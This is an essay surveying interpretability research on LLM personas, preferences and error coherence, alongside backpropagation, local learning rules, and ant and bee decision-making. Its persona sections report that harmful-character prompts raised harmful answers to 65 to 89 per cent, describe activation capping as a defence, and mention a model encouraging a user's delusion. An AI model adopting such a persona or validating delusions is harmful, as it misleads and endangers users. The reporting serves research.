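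Emotion concepts work in much the same way. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues, who had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate stories about particular emotions and extracted directions for 171 emotion concepts from its activity. Steering along these directions changed what the model wrote. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes can detect emotion just as well in models without post-training, which suggests that models learn these concepts from ordinary text. These findings show that "character" includes many separate influences, any of which could affect a given reply, but they don't show that a model feels anything.

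A single direction for the Assistant would be a better candidate for a controller. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for one in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. Then they averaged the model's activity for each role and looked for the main ways the averages differed. In all three models, the biggest difference ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to helpful professionals, such as consultants and reviewers. The Assistant was close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant Axis* as the direction from the average role to the default Assistant.

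Steering along this axis changes who the model claims to be. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally said that Alibaba had developed it. When it was steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo.

The axis also affects whether a model can be tricked into harmful behaviour. Prompts that assigned the models a harmful character got harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the same kind of question asked plainly. To counter this, Lu and colleagues stopped activity along the axis from falling below a threshold $\tau$:

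$$h \leftarrow h + \max(\tau - \langle h, v\rangle,\ 0)\,v$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $v$ is the axis (scaled to length 1), and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the current activity along it. If the threshold is 5, the rule adds 2 when the activity is 3 and nothing when it is 7. In Qwen and Llama, applying this rule across a band of layers cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without reducing scores on four tests of general ability.

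The Assistant persona isn't very stable. In simulated conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis, but they drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own awareness. In one such conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's delusion of awakening a new kind of mind. The user's latest message predicted between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position on the axis.

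The same dependence can also bring back the Assistant persona. After Qwen agreed to play a broker of inside information, a series of ordinary how-to questions returned it to the Assistant's range. It then refused about half the time to help with a fake passport. A controller with a constant aim should resist such changes in the conversation, but here the conversation did much to determine which persona Qwen adopted.

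Lu and colleagues also point out that they tested no leading models and no models with reasoning training. They add that a straight line is probably too simple to represent a persona. For example, "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, although the demon is more likely to help with something harmful.

### What steering a persona proves

Steering a persona, like editing a fact, shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, but not that it normally does. The added direction can also be far stronger than any in ordinary use. When Lu and colleagues steered Llama and Gemma very far from the Assistant, the models began to write mystical, theatrical prose, but this is little evidence of what normally keeps them from writing that way.

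The case for the toxic persona feature is stronger than steering alone would make it, because the feature's activity also rose in models that became malicious without steering. Subtracting the feature improved their behaviour, which suggests that the malicious behaviour depended on it. This isn't conclusive, because subtracting more of a feature than was present pushes the model in the opposite direction, which could improve its behaviour even if the feature hadn't caused the problem.

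Lu and colleagues' threshold is a better test in this respect because it only brings activity back to a value typical of the Assistant. It prevented more than half of the harmful answers, so the axis seems to matter a good deal when a prompt assigns a harmful character. The remaining harmful answers must have had other causes.

To show that a persona normally governs behaviour, researchers would need to use its ordinary activity to predict what a model will do in new kinds of task, and then show that holding this activity fixed removes the differences in behaviour. Even then, the prompt and the weights would determine which persona is selected. A persona direction, like a function vector, carries that selection to later layers.

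### Whether a model has one set of preferences

A model with a central goal should also make consistent choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Utility Engineering* with 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They gave 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and told them to choose one from each pair.

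They then tried to explain each model's choices by giving every outcome $x$ an average value $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for some inconsistency:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ turns the scaled difference in value into a probability. If two outcomes have values of 2 and 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84 per cent of the time. This description fitted better as models got larger.

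Larger models' choices were also more consistent. Choices form a *cycle* when, for example, a model chooses a parrot over a bicycle, a bicycle over a holiday, and a holiday over a parrot. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three options, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. In the largest models the figure was below 1 per cent.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have developed value systems. Their results show that the models' choices are not random, but consistent answers to a questionnaire don't establish that a model pursues a goal. The models only had to answer with a letter, without acting on the choice or giving anything up for it. The consistency could also be a property of the Assistant persona and not of the model as a whole.

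Gilg and colleagues tested this last possibility. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, used the choices to work out a value for each task, and trained a probe to predict these values from the model's activity. On tasks the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated at 0.87 with Gemma's values and 0.94 with Qwen's. They could also move the probability that Gemma would choose the first task in a pair from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent by adding the probe's direction to Gemma's activity on the text of that task and subtracting it on the text of the other. Random directions of the same strength had no effect.

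They then prompted the models to adopt other personas. The preferences of Gemma's evil persona had a slight negative correlation with the Assistant's (−0.15). The probe's predictions had a positive correlation with the evil persona's preferences (0.24), whereas a probe that had learned only what the Assistant likes should have predicted them as badly as the Assistant's own preferences did. The probe rated harmless tasks above harmful ones when Gemma was the Assistant, and the reverse when it was evil. Steering along the probe's direction also changed the choices of all six other personas they tested.

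At least some personas in Gemma therefore represent which task they favour in the same way, but favour different tasks. This is evidence against a single set of preferences that directs every persona. Gilg and colleagues also found no clear sign of preferences belonging to a hidden agent, which some people think lies behind all of a model's personas. Probes trained on several personas might have detected such preferences. This evidence is limited, since the method could miss preferences that don't affect choices between tasks.

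In Qwen, steering had no comparable effect, and a probe trained on the Assistant couldn't predict the preferences of a version trained, not just prompted, to be sadistic. Smaller models may share more between personas because they have less capacity.

### Whether mistakes follow one aim

Preferences between short descriptions may be consistent even if a model can't stick to an aim through a long task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by running models many times on the same task and looking at whether they failed in the same way each time. They split the error into two parts:

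$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

*Bias* is how far the average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much the answers differ from each other. Error is the squared bias plus the variance, and incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an error of 9, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 10 half the time and 12 the other half has an average of 11, so its squared bias and variance are both 1. Its error is only 2 but its incoherence is 50 per cent, so a more accurate model can make less coherent mistakes.

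Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate, so the fact that harder questions require more reasoning doesn't fully explain it.

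Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors became, if anything, less coherent. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a fixed target. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

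The researchers conclude that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. I think that goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

Most of the tasks had a known right answer, and the researchers believe that the training goal and the intended goal hardly differed in them, so the tasks were unlikely to reveal a wrong goal. Varied mistakes are also compatible with a constant aim. A student who wants to pass an exam may give a different guess each time they are asked a question they can't answer. The results are evidence against assuming that a model which gets better at a task must also get steadier at it. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, but a system acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

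### Debate among voices

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that the written workings of reasoning models often resemble an argument between several people, which also complicates the idea of one persona. On a chemistry problem, for example, DeepSeek-R1 objected to its own previous step and proposed another possibility. DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the reasoning training, did neither and got the answer wrong.

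Kim and colleagues compared two reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on 8,262 problems, controlling for the length of their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to change perspective. QwQ-32B exceeded an ordinary Qwen model of the same size by 46 and 38 points on these measures, and was 29 points more likely to set conflicting views against each other.

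Conversational behaviour seems to help models answer correctly. In experiments with small models, rewarding only correct answers in the right format made this behaviour more common. Models trained first on dialogue also improved faster than those trained first on monologues, especially early on.

The same weights produce all the "voices", so the voices are less separate than the word suggests. Another language model identified them by reading the text. Its judgements of conversational behaviour agreed fairly well with a human's, but reading the text can't show that each voice has its own mechanism. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the model simulates a group or a single mind that argues with itself, as people do. The debate is therefore compatible with a single persona, but it shows how a model can compare options without a judge, since each objection becomes part of the text that the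 model reads before it writes the next line. Minsky's society of agents, which Kim and colleagues cite, also settled its conflicts without a judge.

Marks and colleagues' account starts from characters in human text, but the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models rewards results, whether or not any of those characters would have produced them. *The Persona Selection Model* lists as an open question whether more of this training will produce agency that doesn't belong to any persona.

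### Whether a persona amounts to an "I"

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has a theory of the self that needs no inner controller. In *The Book That Changed How We Think About Thinking*, Coy (2026) describes Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as a book about how a sense of "I" can come from neurons that are "individually unintelligent". Hofstadter's answer is the *strange loop*. In *Strange Recursive Loops Versus Natural Recursive Spirals*, kwnorton explains it as a system that models the world, finds a model of itself within that model, and changes because of what it finds. The self is then a pattern in the whole system, so no single part has to be the self.

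Hofstadter's theory allows a machine to have a self, but he has criticised language models. He wrote in 2023 that they "glibly and slickly rehash words and phrases". In May 2026 he published an essay on the subject, "Is there an 'I' in AI?", in a Royal Society journal. kwnorton reports that his answer has changed more than most people who quote him seem to know.

The text a model produces about loops is poor evidence. In *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Marcus reprints a sceptical letter from Hofstadter to someone who believed they had seen signs of consciousness in a chatbot. Hofstadter says he has received dozens of similar emails, which are full of excited phrases written by language models and treat recursion as a "holy grail".

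*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models tended to favour the name of whichever model they identified as, and that giving them a different identity in their instructions could change this preference. A model's representation of itself therefore affects its preferences, which is at least part of the loop that Hofstadter describes. But this part of the "I" can't be what keeps the model's aims constant, because it depends on the prompt.

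## Whether learning needs a central teacher

Training determines a language model's weights, and any lasting aim in the model would have to come from those weights. If training needs a teacher that knows what the network is for and arranges its parts accordingly, then explaining the network's behaviour still requires a central controller, which is the teacher rather than a part of the network.

Connectionists say that learning, like behaviour, needs no central controller, because each weight changes by a simple rule without information about the network's overall purpose. But according to Science and Culture Today (2026), Suri and McClelland accept that the brain can't use the learning method behind modern AI, so an account of how one learns may not apply to the other.

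### How backpropagation changes two weights

Nearly all modern networks learn by *gradient descent*. The trainers choose a *loss*, a number that measures how bad the network's output is. The *gradient* for a weight is how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly, and each training step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. *Backpropagation*, the usual way to calculate the gradients, starts at the output and works backwards.

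A chain of three units is enough to show how it works. The input $x$ reaches a hidden unit through weight $w_1$, and the hidden unit's activity reaches the output through weight $w_2$:

$$y = w_2 \times w_1 \times x$$

Suppose that $x$ is 1, $w_1$ is 0.5 and $w_2$ is 2. The hidden activity is then 0.5 and the output is 1. If the target is 2 and the loss is half the squared error, $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-2)^2$, the gradients are

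$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = (y-2)\,w_2\,x = -1 \times 2 \times 1 = -2$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = (y-2)\,w_1\,x = -1 \times 0.5 = -0.5$$

Both derivatives are negative, so raising either weight would lower the loss. With a step size of 0.1, $w_1$ rises by 0.2 to 0.7 and $w_2$ rises by 0.05 to 2.05. The output moves from 1 to 1.435.

Each gradient is the product of something available at the connection and something that comes from elsewhere.

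| Weight | Activity arriving at the connection | Error signal from further on | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | $x$ = 1 | $(y-2) \times w_2$ = −2 | −2 |
| $w_2$ | $w_1 x$ = 0.5 | $y-2$ = −1 | −0.5 |

The error signal for $w_1$ depends on the strength of a different connection, $w_2$. A computer program can look this number up. In a brain, a synapse carries signals only one way, so the error would have to return by a separate route with the same strength as $w_2$. *Self-Assembly of a Biologically Plausible Learning Circuit* (Liao, Ziyin and colleagues, 2024) gives this *weight transport* problem as the main reason most neuroscientists doubt that brains use backpropagation directly.

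Each weight's update is calculated as if the other weight will stay the same. Raising $w_1$ to 1 would reach the target if $w_2$ didn't change, and so would raising $w_2$ to 4 if $w_1$ didn't change. Making both changes at once would give an output of 4, twice the target. Training avoids this by taking small steps and measuring the error again after each one, so both weights can contribute to the correction without a plan that divides it between them.

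### One loss for the whole network

One could reasonably object that this training is about as central as teaching could be. People choose one loss for the whole network, and software outside the network then calculates an error signal for every weight and changes all the weights together.

The gradient-based training procedure has most of the features of a central controller, and fits that description better than any part researchers have found inside a trained network. It has access to every activity and every weight. Control over learning is concentrated in it, since learning stops without it. Its one aim is to lower the loss, however much the examples vary. It also compares outcomes in a limited way, because a gradient shows whether slightly raising or lowering a weight would reduce the loss.

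The target also comes entirely from outside the network, and nothing in the two weights favours one target over another. If the trainers had chosen a target of 0 for the chain, the same rule would have lowered $w_1$ to 0.3 and $w_2$ to 1.95, and the output would have fallen to 0.585.

A defender of the connectionist view can accept all this and reply that the loss measures how wrong the output was but doesn't specify how to organise the parts. In the chain, the trainers chose the output, but any two weights whose product is 2 would produce it. Repeating the training step takes the weights from 0.5 and 2 to about 0.94 and 2.14. If they had started at 4 and 0.25, they would have ended near 4 and 0.5.

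The same is true of larger networks. The reward that trained the Sokoban network, for example, didn't specify path channels or routes that grow from both ends.

The reply understates what backpropagation provides. A network with a billion weights receives a separate error signal for each weight at every step, which is far more information than a single score. But these signals don't come from a design for the finished network. They depend partly on its current weights, so how the network is organised now helps determine how it will change. The signal for $w_1$ was −2 only because $w_2$ was 2; if $w_2$ had been −2 and the output error the same, the signal would have been +2.

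People also supply less of the detail than the word "teacher" suggests. A language model spends most of its training predicting the next token in existing text, so the text provides the answers. This is called *self-supervised learning*. The model's error, or loss, is commonly measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The neuroscientist Blake Richards told Quanta Magazine (2022) that he had no doubt self-supervised learning made up 90 per cent of what the brain does, though this figure is an expert's impression rather than a measurement.

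People still choose the text a language model learns from and the task of predicting it, and in later training they add examples or rewards for the behaviour they want. The objection is therefore right that people supply the purpose, but the reply is correct that nobody has to plan the network's organisation. The finished network runs without using the loss, so whether training also gives it an objective of its own is a separate question.

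### Rules that need less from outside

Several learning rules don't need everything that backpropagation requires. The oldest is based on a 1949 proposal by the psychologist Donald Hebb that the connection between two neurons strengthens when one repeatedly helps to fire the other. In its simplest form, *Hebbian learning* changes a weight by a small fraction of the product of the two units' activities, so it uses only information available at the connection.

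In the chain, $w_1$ connects activities of 1 and 0.5, and $w_2$ connects activities of 0.5 and 1. With the same step size of 0.1, both weights rise by 0.05 and the output rises to about 1.13. The output moves toward the target at first, but it passes 2 on the sixth step and keeps growing. It would have done the same if the target had been 0, because the target doesn't appear in the rule. More elaborate versions stop the growth, but a rule that uses only the two activities still has no information about the target.

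Hebbian learning is more useful when the pattern to learn is already present in the activity, as with Hopfield's rule for storing memories. The developing eye may be a natural example. Before a young animal can see, waves of spontaneous activity cross its retina, so neighbouring cells tend to fire together. A Hebbian rule can use this shared timing to connect neighbours to neighbours. The Transmitter's *When is self-organization a mechanism in brain development?* (2026) describes these waves as a system that can build structure without external guidance.

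*Feedback alignment*, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues proposed in 2016, still computes the error from a target, but sends it back through fixed random weights instead of weights that match the forward ones. Its success is surprising because a random weight can easily lead to a change in the wrong direction.

Suppose the return weight in the chain is −0.7 instead of 2. The first step then lowers $w_1$ to 0.43 when it should have raised $w_1$, and the output falls from 1 to 0.88. The output keeps falling for another ten steps, to well below zero. Meanwhile $w_1$ becomes negative, which reverses the direction in which $w_2$ changes, and eventually $w_2$ becomes negative too. Two negative weights have a positive product, so the output rises again and is within 0.05 of the target after 20 steps. The weights settle near −2.19 and −0.91. The return weight never changed, but $w_2$ now has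 the same sign as the return weight, so the error signal now changes $w_1$ in the right direction.

*Predictive coding* makes the error local instead. During training it holds the output at its target and lets the hidden activity shift until it fits both neighbours as well as possible. In the original chain, the input predicts a hidden activity of 0.5, and a hidden activity of $h$ predicts an output of $2h$. With the output held at 2, the sum of the two squared prediction errors is smallest when $h$ is 0.9. The hidden activity is then 0.4 above its predicted value of 0.5, and the output is 0.2 above its predicted value of 1.8.

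Each weight changes by a tenth of the activity at its sending end times the prediction error at its receiving end. $w_1$ gains 0.04 and $w_2$ gains 0.018, so when the chain next runs freely, its output is 1.09. Both numbers in each product are available at the connection. But the hidden unit can settle at 0.9 only if the output error reaches it through a connection as strong as $w_2$. The basic version of predictive coding therefore still needs backward connections that match the forward ones, and something outside the network still has to supply the target output of 2.

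### A network that assembles its own feedback

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to do without a ready-made return path in a study published in *PNAS* on 9 October 2026. Michalowski (2026) explains in *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* that the network starts as randomly connected units with simple rules for changing their connections. Qianli Liao, one of the study's three first authors, told her that the brain "doesn't have an external designer or architect", so he wants to know how simple rules could organise it.

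A preprint from the same group, *A Cortical Motif for Learning with Vectorized Errors* (Liao, Ziyin and colleagues, 2026), describes in detail what appears to be the same model. The model has two parallel networks. The forward network turns an image into a guess about what it shows, and the feedback network carries the error back from the output, layer by layer. Connections also run between the two networks in both directions. All four sets of connections start out random and change during learning.

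The forward and feedback connections follow nearly the same rule. A weight changes in proportion to the activity of the sending unit times a signal at the receiving unit, and it also shrinks slightly at every step. For the forward connections, that signal comes from the feedback network, not from the receiving unit's own response to its input. Liao and colleagues say that a unit's own response would only strengthen connections arbitrarily, which is what happened when the Hebbian rule drove the chain past its target. The McGovern Institute (2026), where the group works, summarises the rules with the saying that neurons that fire together wire together, which isn't quite accurate for the forward connections.

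Matching paths can arise under this rule without anything copying a weight. Take a forward unit and a feedback unit with a connection in each direction. The product of their activities is the same whichever way the signal travels, so if the two connections learn at the same rate, they always gain the same amount. Suppose that they start at 0.9 and 0.1 and that each loses 10 per cent of its strength at every step. The gains cancel out of the difference between them, which shrinks from 0.8 to 0.72, then to 0.648, and is below 0.08 after 22 steps. (The numbers are illustrative.)

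Liao and colleagues prove that once the connections between the two networks have nearly stopped changing, and if the feedback network is large enough, the forward weights change by approximately

$$\Delta W \approx H\,\Delta W_{\text{gradient}} - \gamma W, \qquad H = \bar V\,\bar V^{\top}$$

Here $\Delta W_{\text{gradient}}$ is the step that gradient descent would take, $\gamma W$ is the shrinkage, and $\bar V$ contains the weights from the feedback network to the forward one. With one unit in each layer, $H$ is the square of one weight. If that weight is 0.5 or −0.5, $H$ is 0.25, and a gradient step of 0.2 becomes 0.05. Because a square can't be negative, $H$ can change the size of the step but can't reverse it. The matrix version has the same property, which is why the loss still tends to fall. The proof doesn't cover the early period, when the connections between the networks are changing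 fast.

The preprint compares the network's accuracy with that of similar networks trained in other ways, averaged over five runs. The table shows results for five of the seven tests.

| Test | Backpropagation | Feedback alignment | Self-assembling network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.4% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 78.2% | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| Chest X-rays (ChestMNIST) | 73.3% | 70.4% | 73.2% |
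| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50.4% | 47.9% | 51.9% |
| Larger photographs (STL-10) | 41.0% | 39.3% | 41.5% |

The self-assembling network did about as well as backpropagation, and feedback alignment was never more than three points behind. The self-assembling network's small lead over backpropagation shouldn't count for much, because the researchers tried 64 combinations of learning rates for their own network and used the best. The tests are also easy by current standards, and modern image networks get well over 95 per cent on CIFAR-10. The 2024 version of the model had only five layers, with 200 units in each hidden layer. These results are weak evidence about whether such rules could train a large language model. The comparison also didn't include Hebbian learning or predictive coding.

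In two further experiments, Liao and colleagues found that accuracy depended on which connections could learn. When only the forward weights learned, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 40 per cent, no better than that of a network without hidden non-linear units. It rose to about 46 per cent when the connections from the feedback network to the forward one also learned, and to the level of backpropagation when all four sets learned.

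In the other experiment, they replaced the separate error signals in each layer with one number that all its units shared, and learning became substantially worse. Mark Harnett, another of the researchers, says in MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* that chemicals that broadcast one signal to many neurons can support learning in the brain, but inefficiently. The preprint cites recent experiments on mice as evidence that the cortex also has error signals specific to particular neurons. These experiments suggest that detailed feedback works better than a single broadcast signal, but not that whatever produces the feedback must understand the task.

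The network can fairly be called self-organising if the term covers only its connections. A separate module still calculates the error from the correct labels. The researchers chose the loss, the two-network layout, the learning rates and the order of events, in which the forward network finishes before the feedback network starts. Liao says that such a network doesn't necessarily learn as the brain does. However, a designer no longer needs to build an exact route from the error to each weight. Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio (2025), in *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines*, claim that a broad class of local rules can carry out gradient learning. If so, this circuit would be one of many capable of it.

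### Where the rules come from

Another way to reduce the role of a central teacher is to give up the single loss. A group in Göttingen has built networks from "infomorphic neurons", which learn independently, according to Lab Manager's *Artificial Neurons Organize Themselves*. Downes (2025) quotes an announcement that each unit "decides itself which input is relevant and which is not". Downes explains that the units have more specifically defined learning objectives, so "decides" need not imply a homunculus inside each unit. The researchers still had to define these objectives, but applied them to individual units instead of the network's output.

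In animals, no engineer defines the objectives or the rules, and the genome is too small to hold a finished wiring plan. Kerstjens and Zador, in *Could a computer scientist build a brain?*, put the size of a genome at about one gigabyte and the human brain at around 10 billion neurons. Identifying one of those neurons takes about 33 bits, so listing just one connection per neuron would take roughly 41 gigabytes, and real neurons have far more connections. The Transmitter's *The genome offers a recipe, not a blueprint, for the brain* (2026) says that genes set the rules and much of the rest comes from self-organisation. The code that trains a language model is likewise tiny compared with the weights it produces, although the weights also reflect an enormous amount of text.

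A search can also find learning rules. In *Discovering Heterogeneous Synaptic Plasticity Rules via Large-Scale Neural Evolution*, Ye and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary algorithm, which varies candidate rules and keeps the ones that score well. The search produced several families of local rules with very different equations but similar behaviour. Nobody wrote those rules, but the researchers chose to score them on task performance and biological plausibility.

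## How far the comparison with brains and insect colonies holds

People who think organised behaviour needs no controller often point to animals. In *The Emergent Mind*, Suri and McClelland introduce emergence with starling flocks and ant colonies. In Scientific American's *The Collective Wisdom of Ants*, the biologist Deborah Gordon compares ants with starlings, neurons and molecules as systems that work without central control. An ant colony can find a short route to food and move workers to the jobs that need doing, although its queen gives no orders. Biologists know a good deal about how colonies do this.

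### How ants choose a branch

In the *double-bridge* experiment, ants walk to food over a bridge that splits into two branches and joins up again. As they walk, they leave a *pheromone*, a scent that attracts other ants. *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron and Deneubourg, 1989) described how the colony comes to prefer one branch. *A new approach in understanding pheromone based collective behavior of ants* (von Thienen, 2016) summarises the results. When one branch was twice as long as the other, more than 80 per cent of the ants took the short branch in 13 of 14 trials. When the branches were equally long, more than 80 per cent of the ants took the same branch in 23 of 26 trials. They favoured one branch in 10 of those trials and the other in 13.

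Deneubourg, Aron and Goss (1990), in *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the argentine ant*, gave a formula for the probability that the next ant takes branch A:

$$P(A) = \frac{(k+A)^n}{(k+A)^n + (k+B)^n}$$

On the right-hand side, $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of ants that have already taken each branch. The constant $k$ is the attraction of an unmarked branch, so a large $k$ means that many ants must cross before the scent makes much difference. The exponent $n$ sets how strongly ants favour the branch with more scent. The published values are $k = 20$ and $n = 2$.

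If 10 ants have crossed by A and none by B, the next ant takes A with probability 30² / (30² + 20²), or 69 per cent. After 30 crossings by A and none by B, the probability is 50² / (50² + 20²), or 86 per cent. A small lead tends to grow. After 60 crossings by A and 40 by B, the next ant takes A with probability 64 per cent, which is more than A's 60 per cent share of crossings so far.

The colony settles on the short branch because ants that take it reach the food first. Suppose ten ants set out on each branch. When the ten on the short branch reach the food, that branch already has their scent, while the far end of the long branch has none. Each ant therefore has a 69 per cent chance of returning by the short branch, and those that do add more scent to it. No ant has to walk both branches or compare their lengths.

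This method can also keep a colony on a longer route. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues (1997) explain in *Self-organization in Social Insects* that it doesn't let ants switch to a short branch that appears after the long one is in use. With 100 crossings on the long branch and none on the short one, the formula gives the short branch a probability of under 3 per cent. The colony usually ends up with the short branch when both are open from the start, but a system that selected by comparing outcomes would also switch to a short branch added later, once it had information about it.

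Crowding can change which branch ants choose, again without a supervisor. In *Road rage keeps ants moving smoothly*, Milius reports an experiment with two branches in which ants kept to one branch if it was as wide as a finger. When the branches were 6 millimetres wide or less, ants collided head-on and pushed some others onto the emptier branch. Both branches soon carried traffic in both directions.

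### What each ant does

The formula describes the choices of a colony, and it is tempting to assume that each ant follows it too. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, tested this by filming ants in an empty arena. They estimated the scent at each spot from the number of ants that had passed it, then looked at how ants turned, using about 600,000 measurements of movement. On average, an ant turned towards the stronger scent by an angle proportional to

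$$\frac{L-R}{L+R}$$

where $L$ and $R$ are the amounts of scent on its left and right. This is a version of *Weber's law*, which says that animals respond to the relative difference between two stimuli. It contains nothing like the exponent of 2, which makes ants favour the stronger scent out of proportion.

Perna and colleagues explain the mismatch by the randomness of the ants' movements. The biggest average turn was about 35 degrees, and individual turns varied by about the same amount. In a simplified version of their calculation, if the scent is 60 on the left and 40 on the right, the average turn is 7 degrees to the left, and after one step an ant has turned left with probability 58 per cent. After four similar steps, the average turns add up to 28 degrees, but the typical random variation only doubles, to 70 degrees, because random turns partly cancel. The probability of having turned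 left rises to 66 per cent, so the final choice isn't proportional to the scent even though each response is.

The size of the exponent is also uncertain. Le Goff and Soulier (2017), in *Parameter Estimation of a Two-Colored Urn Model Class*, point out that earlier researchers estimated it by fitting a curve, by eye or calculation, without working out the uncertainty in their estimates. This matters because the long-run split between the branches depends on the exponent. If it is above 1, all the ants eventually use one branch. If it is exactly 1, the split settles at a level that varies from trial to trial, and if it is below 1, the ants end up divided equally.

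In each of 50 trials, Le Goff and Soulier sent 100 ants, one at a time, to a fork without food. The ants seemed to settle on a branch in fewer than ten trials. The best estimates were an exponent of 1.07 and a $k$ of 3.26, but the exponent could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 1.99. With the best estimates, 60 crossings on A and 40 on B give A a probability of 60 per cent, so the lead no longer tends to grow. A hundred ants may be too few to show a preference that develops slowly, and these ants made no return trips from food. The results don't contradict the bridge experiments, but they show that the famous constants are only rough estimates.

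Because this formula predicted the behaviour of ant colonies well, researchers mistakenly took it to describe the individual ant. Similarly, an equation that fits a language model's choices between outcomes may not describe the parts of the network.

### Jobs without orders

A colony also has to divide its workers among jobs such as foraging, caring for the young and repairing the nest. According to Gordon's *Interaction Networks and the Regulation of Ant Colony Behavior*, no ant gives instructions or can assess what the colony needs. An ant responds to how often it has recently met other ants. Most of these meetings are brief touches of the antennae, which ants use to smell each other.

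Gordon and her group use models from neuroscience to study how ants respond to meeting one another. As she explains in ASCB's *Ants Self-Organize, Just like Cells in Nervous Systems and Embryos*, each meeting produces a response inside the ant that fades. If an ant has enough meetings in a short time, it becomes likely to act, for example by going out to forage.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that each meeting with a returning forager adds 1 to a waiting ant's running total, that the total loses a fifth of its value every ten seconds, and that the ant leaves the nest when the total reaches 3. With a meeting every ten seconds, the total reaches 3.36 at the fifth meeting and the ant leaves. With a meeting every twenty seconds, the total never rises above 2.78, however long the ant waits. When food is plentiful, foragers return sooner, waiting ants meet them more often, and more ants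 go out. The number of foragers therefore follows the food supply, although the waiting ants get information about the supply only from these meetings.

In 1993 Gordon suggested to Stanford University News Service that the same kind of rule could help ants search an area. In a larger space they bump into each other less often, and each could change the shape of its path in response. The ants would then cover the space properly without any of them measuring it.

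People usually call the way ants share work a division of labour. Gordon (2015), in *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects*, considers the phrase misleading because there is little evidence that individual ants stick to one job. The phrase also draws attention to differences between ants, when the explanation is mostly in their interactions. Researchers who name a unit or attention head after one job it does can make a similar mistake, since the same part may do something else on other inputs.

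### How a swarm chooses a home

Honeybees provide the closest known match between a colony and a brain. When a swarm leaves its hive, several hundred scouts look for a new nest site. A scout that finds one returns and performs a *waggle dance*, which directs other scouts to the site. Those scouts inspect it and may dance for it too. The swarm chooses a site when the number of scouts there passes a threshold. The scouts then make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up for the flight.

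In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) studied a signal that helps end these dances. A bee butts her head against the dancer and vibrates for about a fifth of a second. One signal seldom has a visible effect, but several make the dancer more likely to stop.

Researchers put two honeybee swarms, one after the other, on an island without natural nest sites and gave each a choice of two identical boxes. They marked scouts at one box with pink paint and those at the other with yellow, so they could see which scouts signalled to which. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts for the other box and 24 from scouts for their own. After the choice, scouts signalled about equally to dancers for both boxes, which shut down recruitment before the flight.

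When a swarm had only one box, 26 per cent of dancers received stop signals during the first phase, compared with 66 per cent when there were two. We would expect this difference if the signals are mainly a way for rival groups to suppress each other.

In 2001, Marius Usher and James McClelland published a well-known model of decisions in the brain, in which groups of neurons suppress each other in a similar way. Each group adds up evidence for one option, loses some of its activity over time, and inhibits the others in proportion to its own activity. Seeley and colleagues found the same pattern in the bees.

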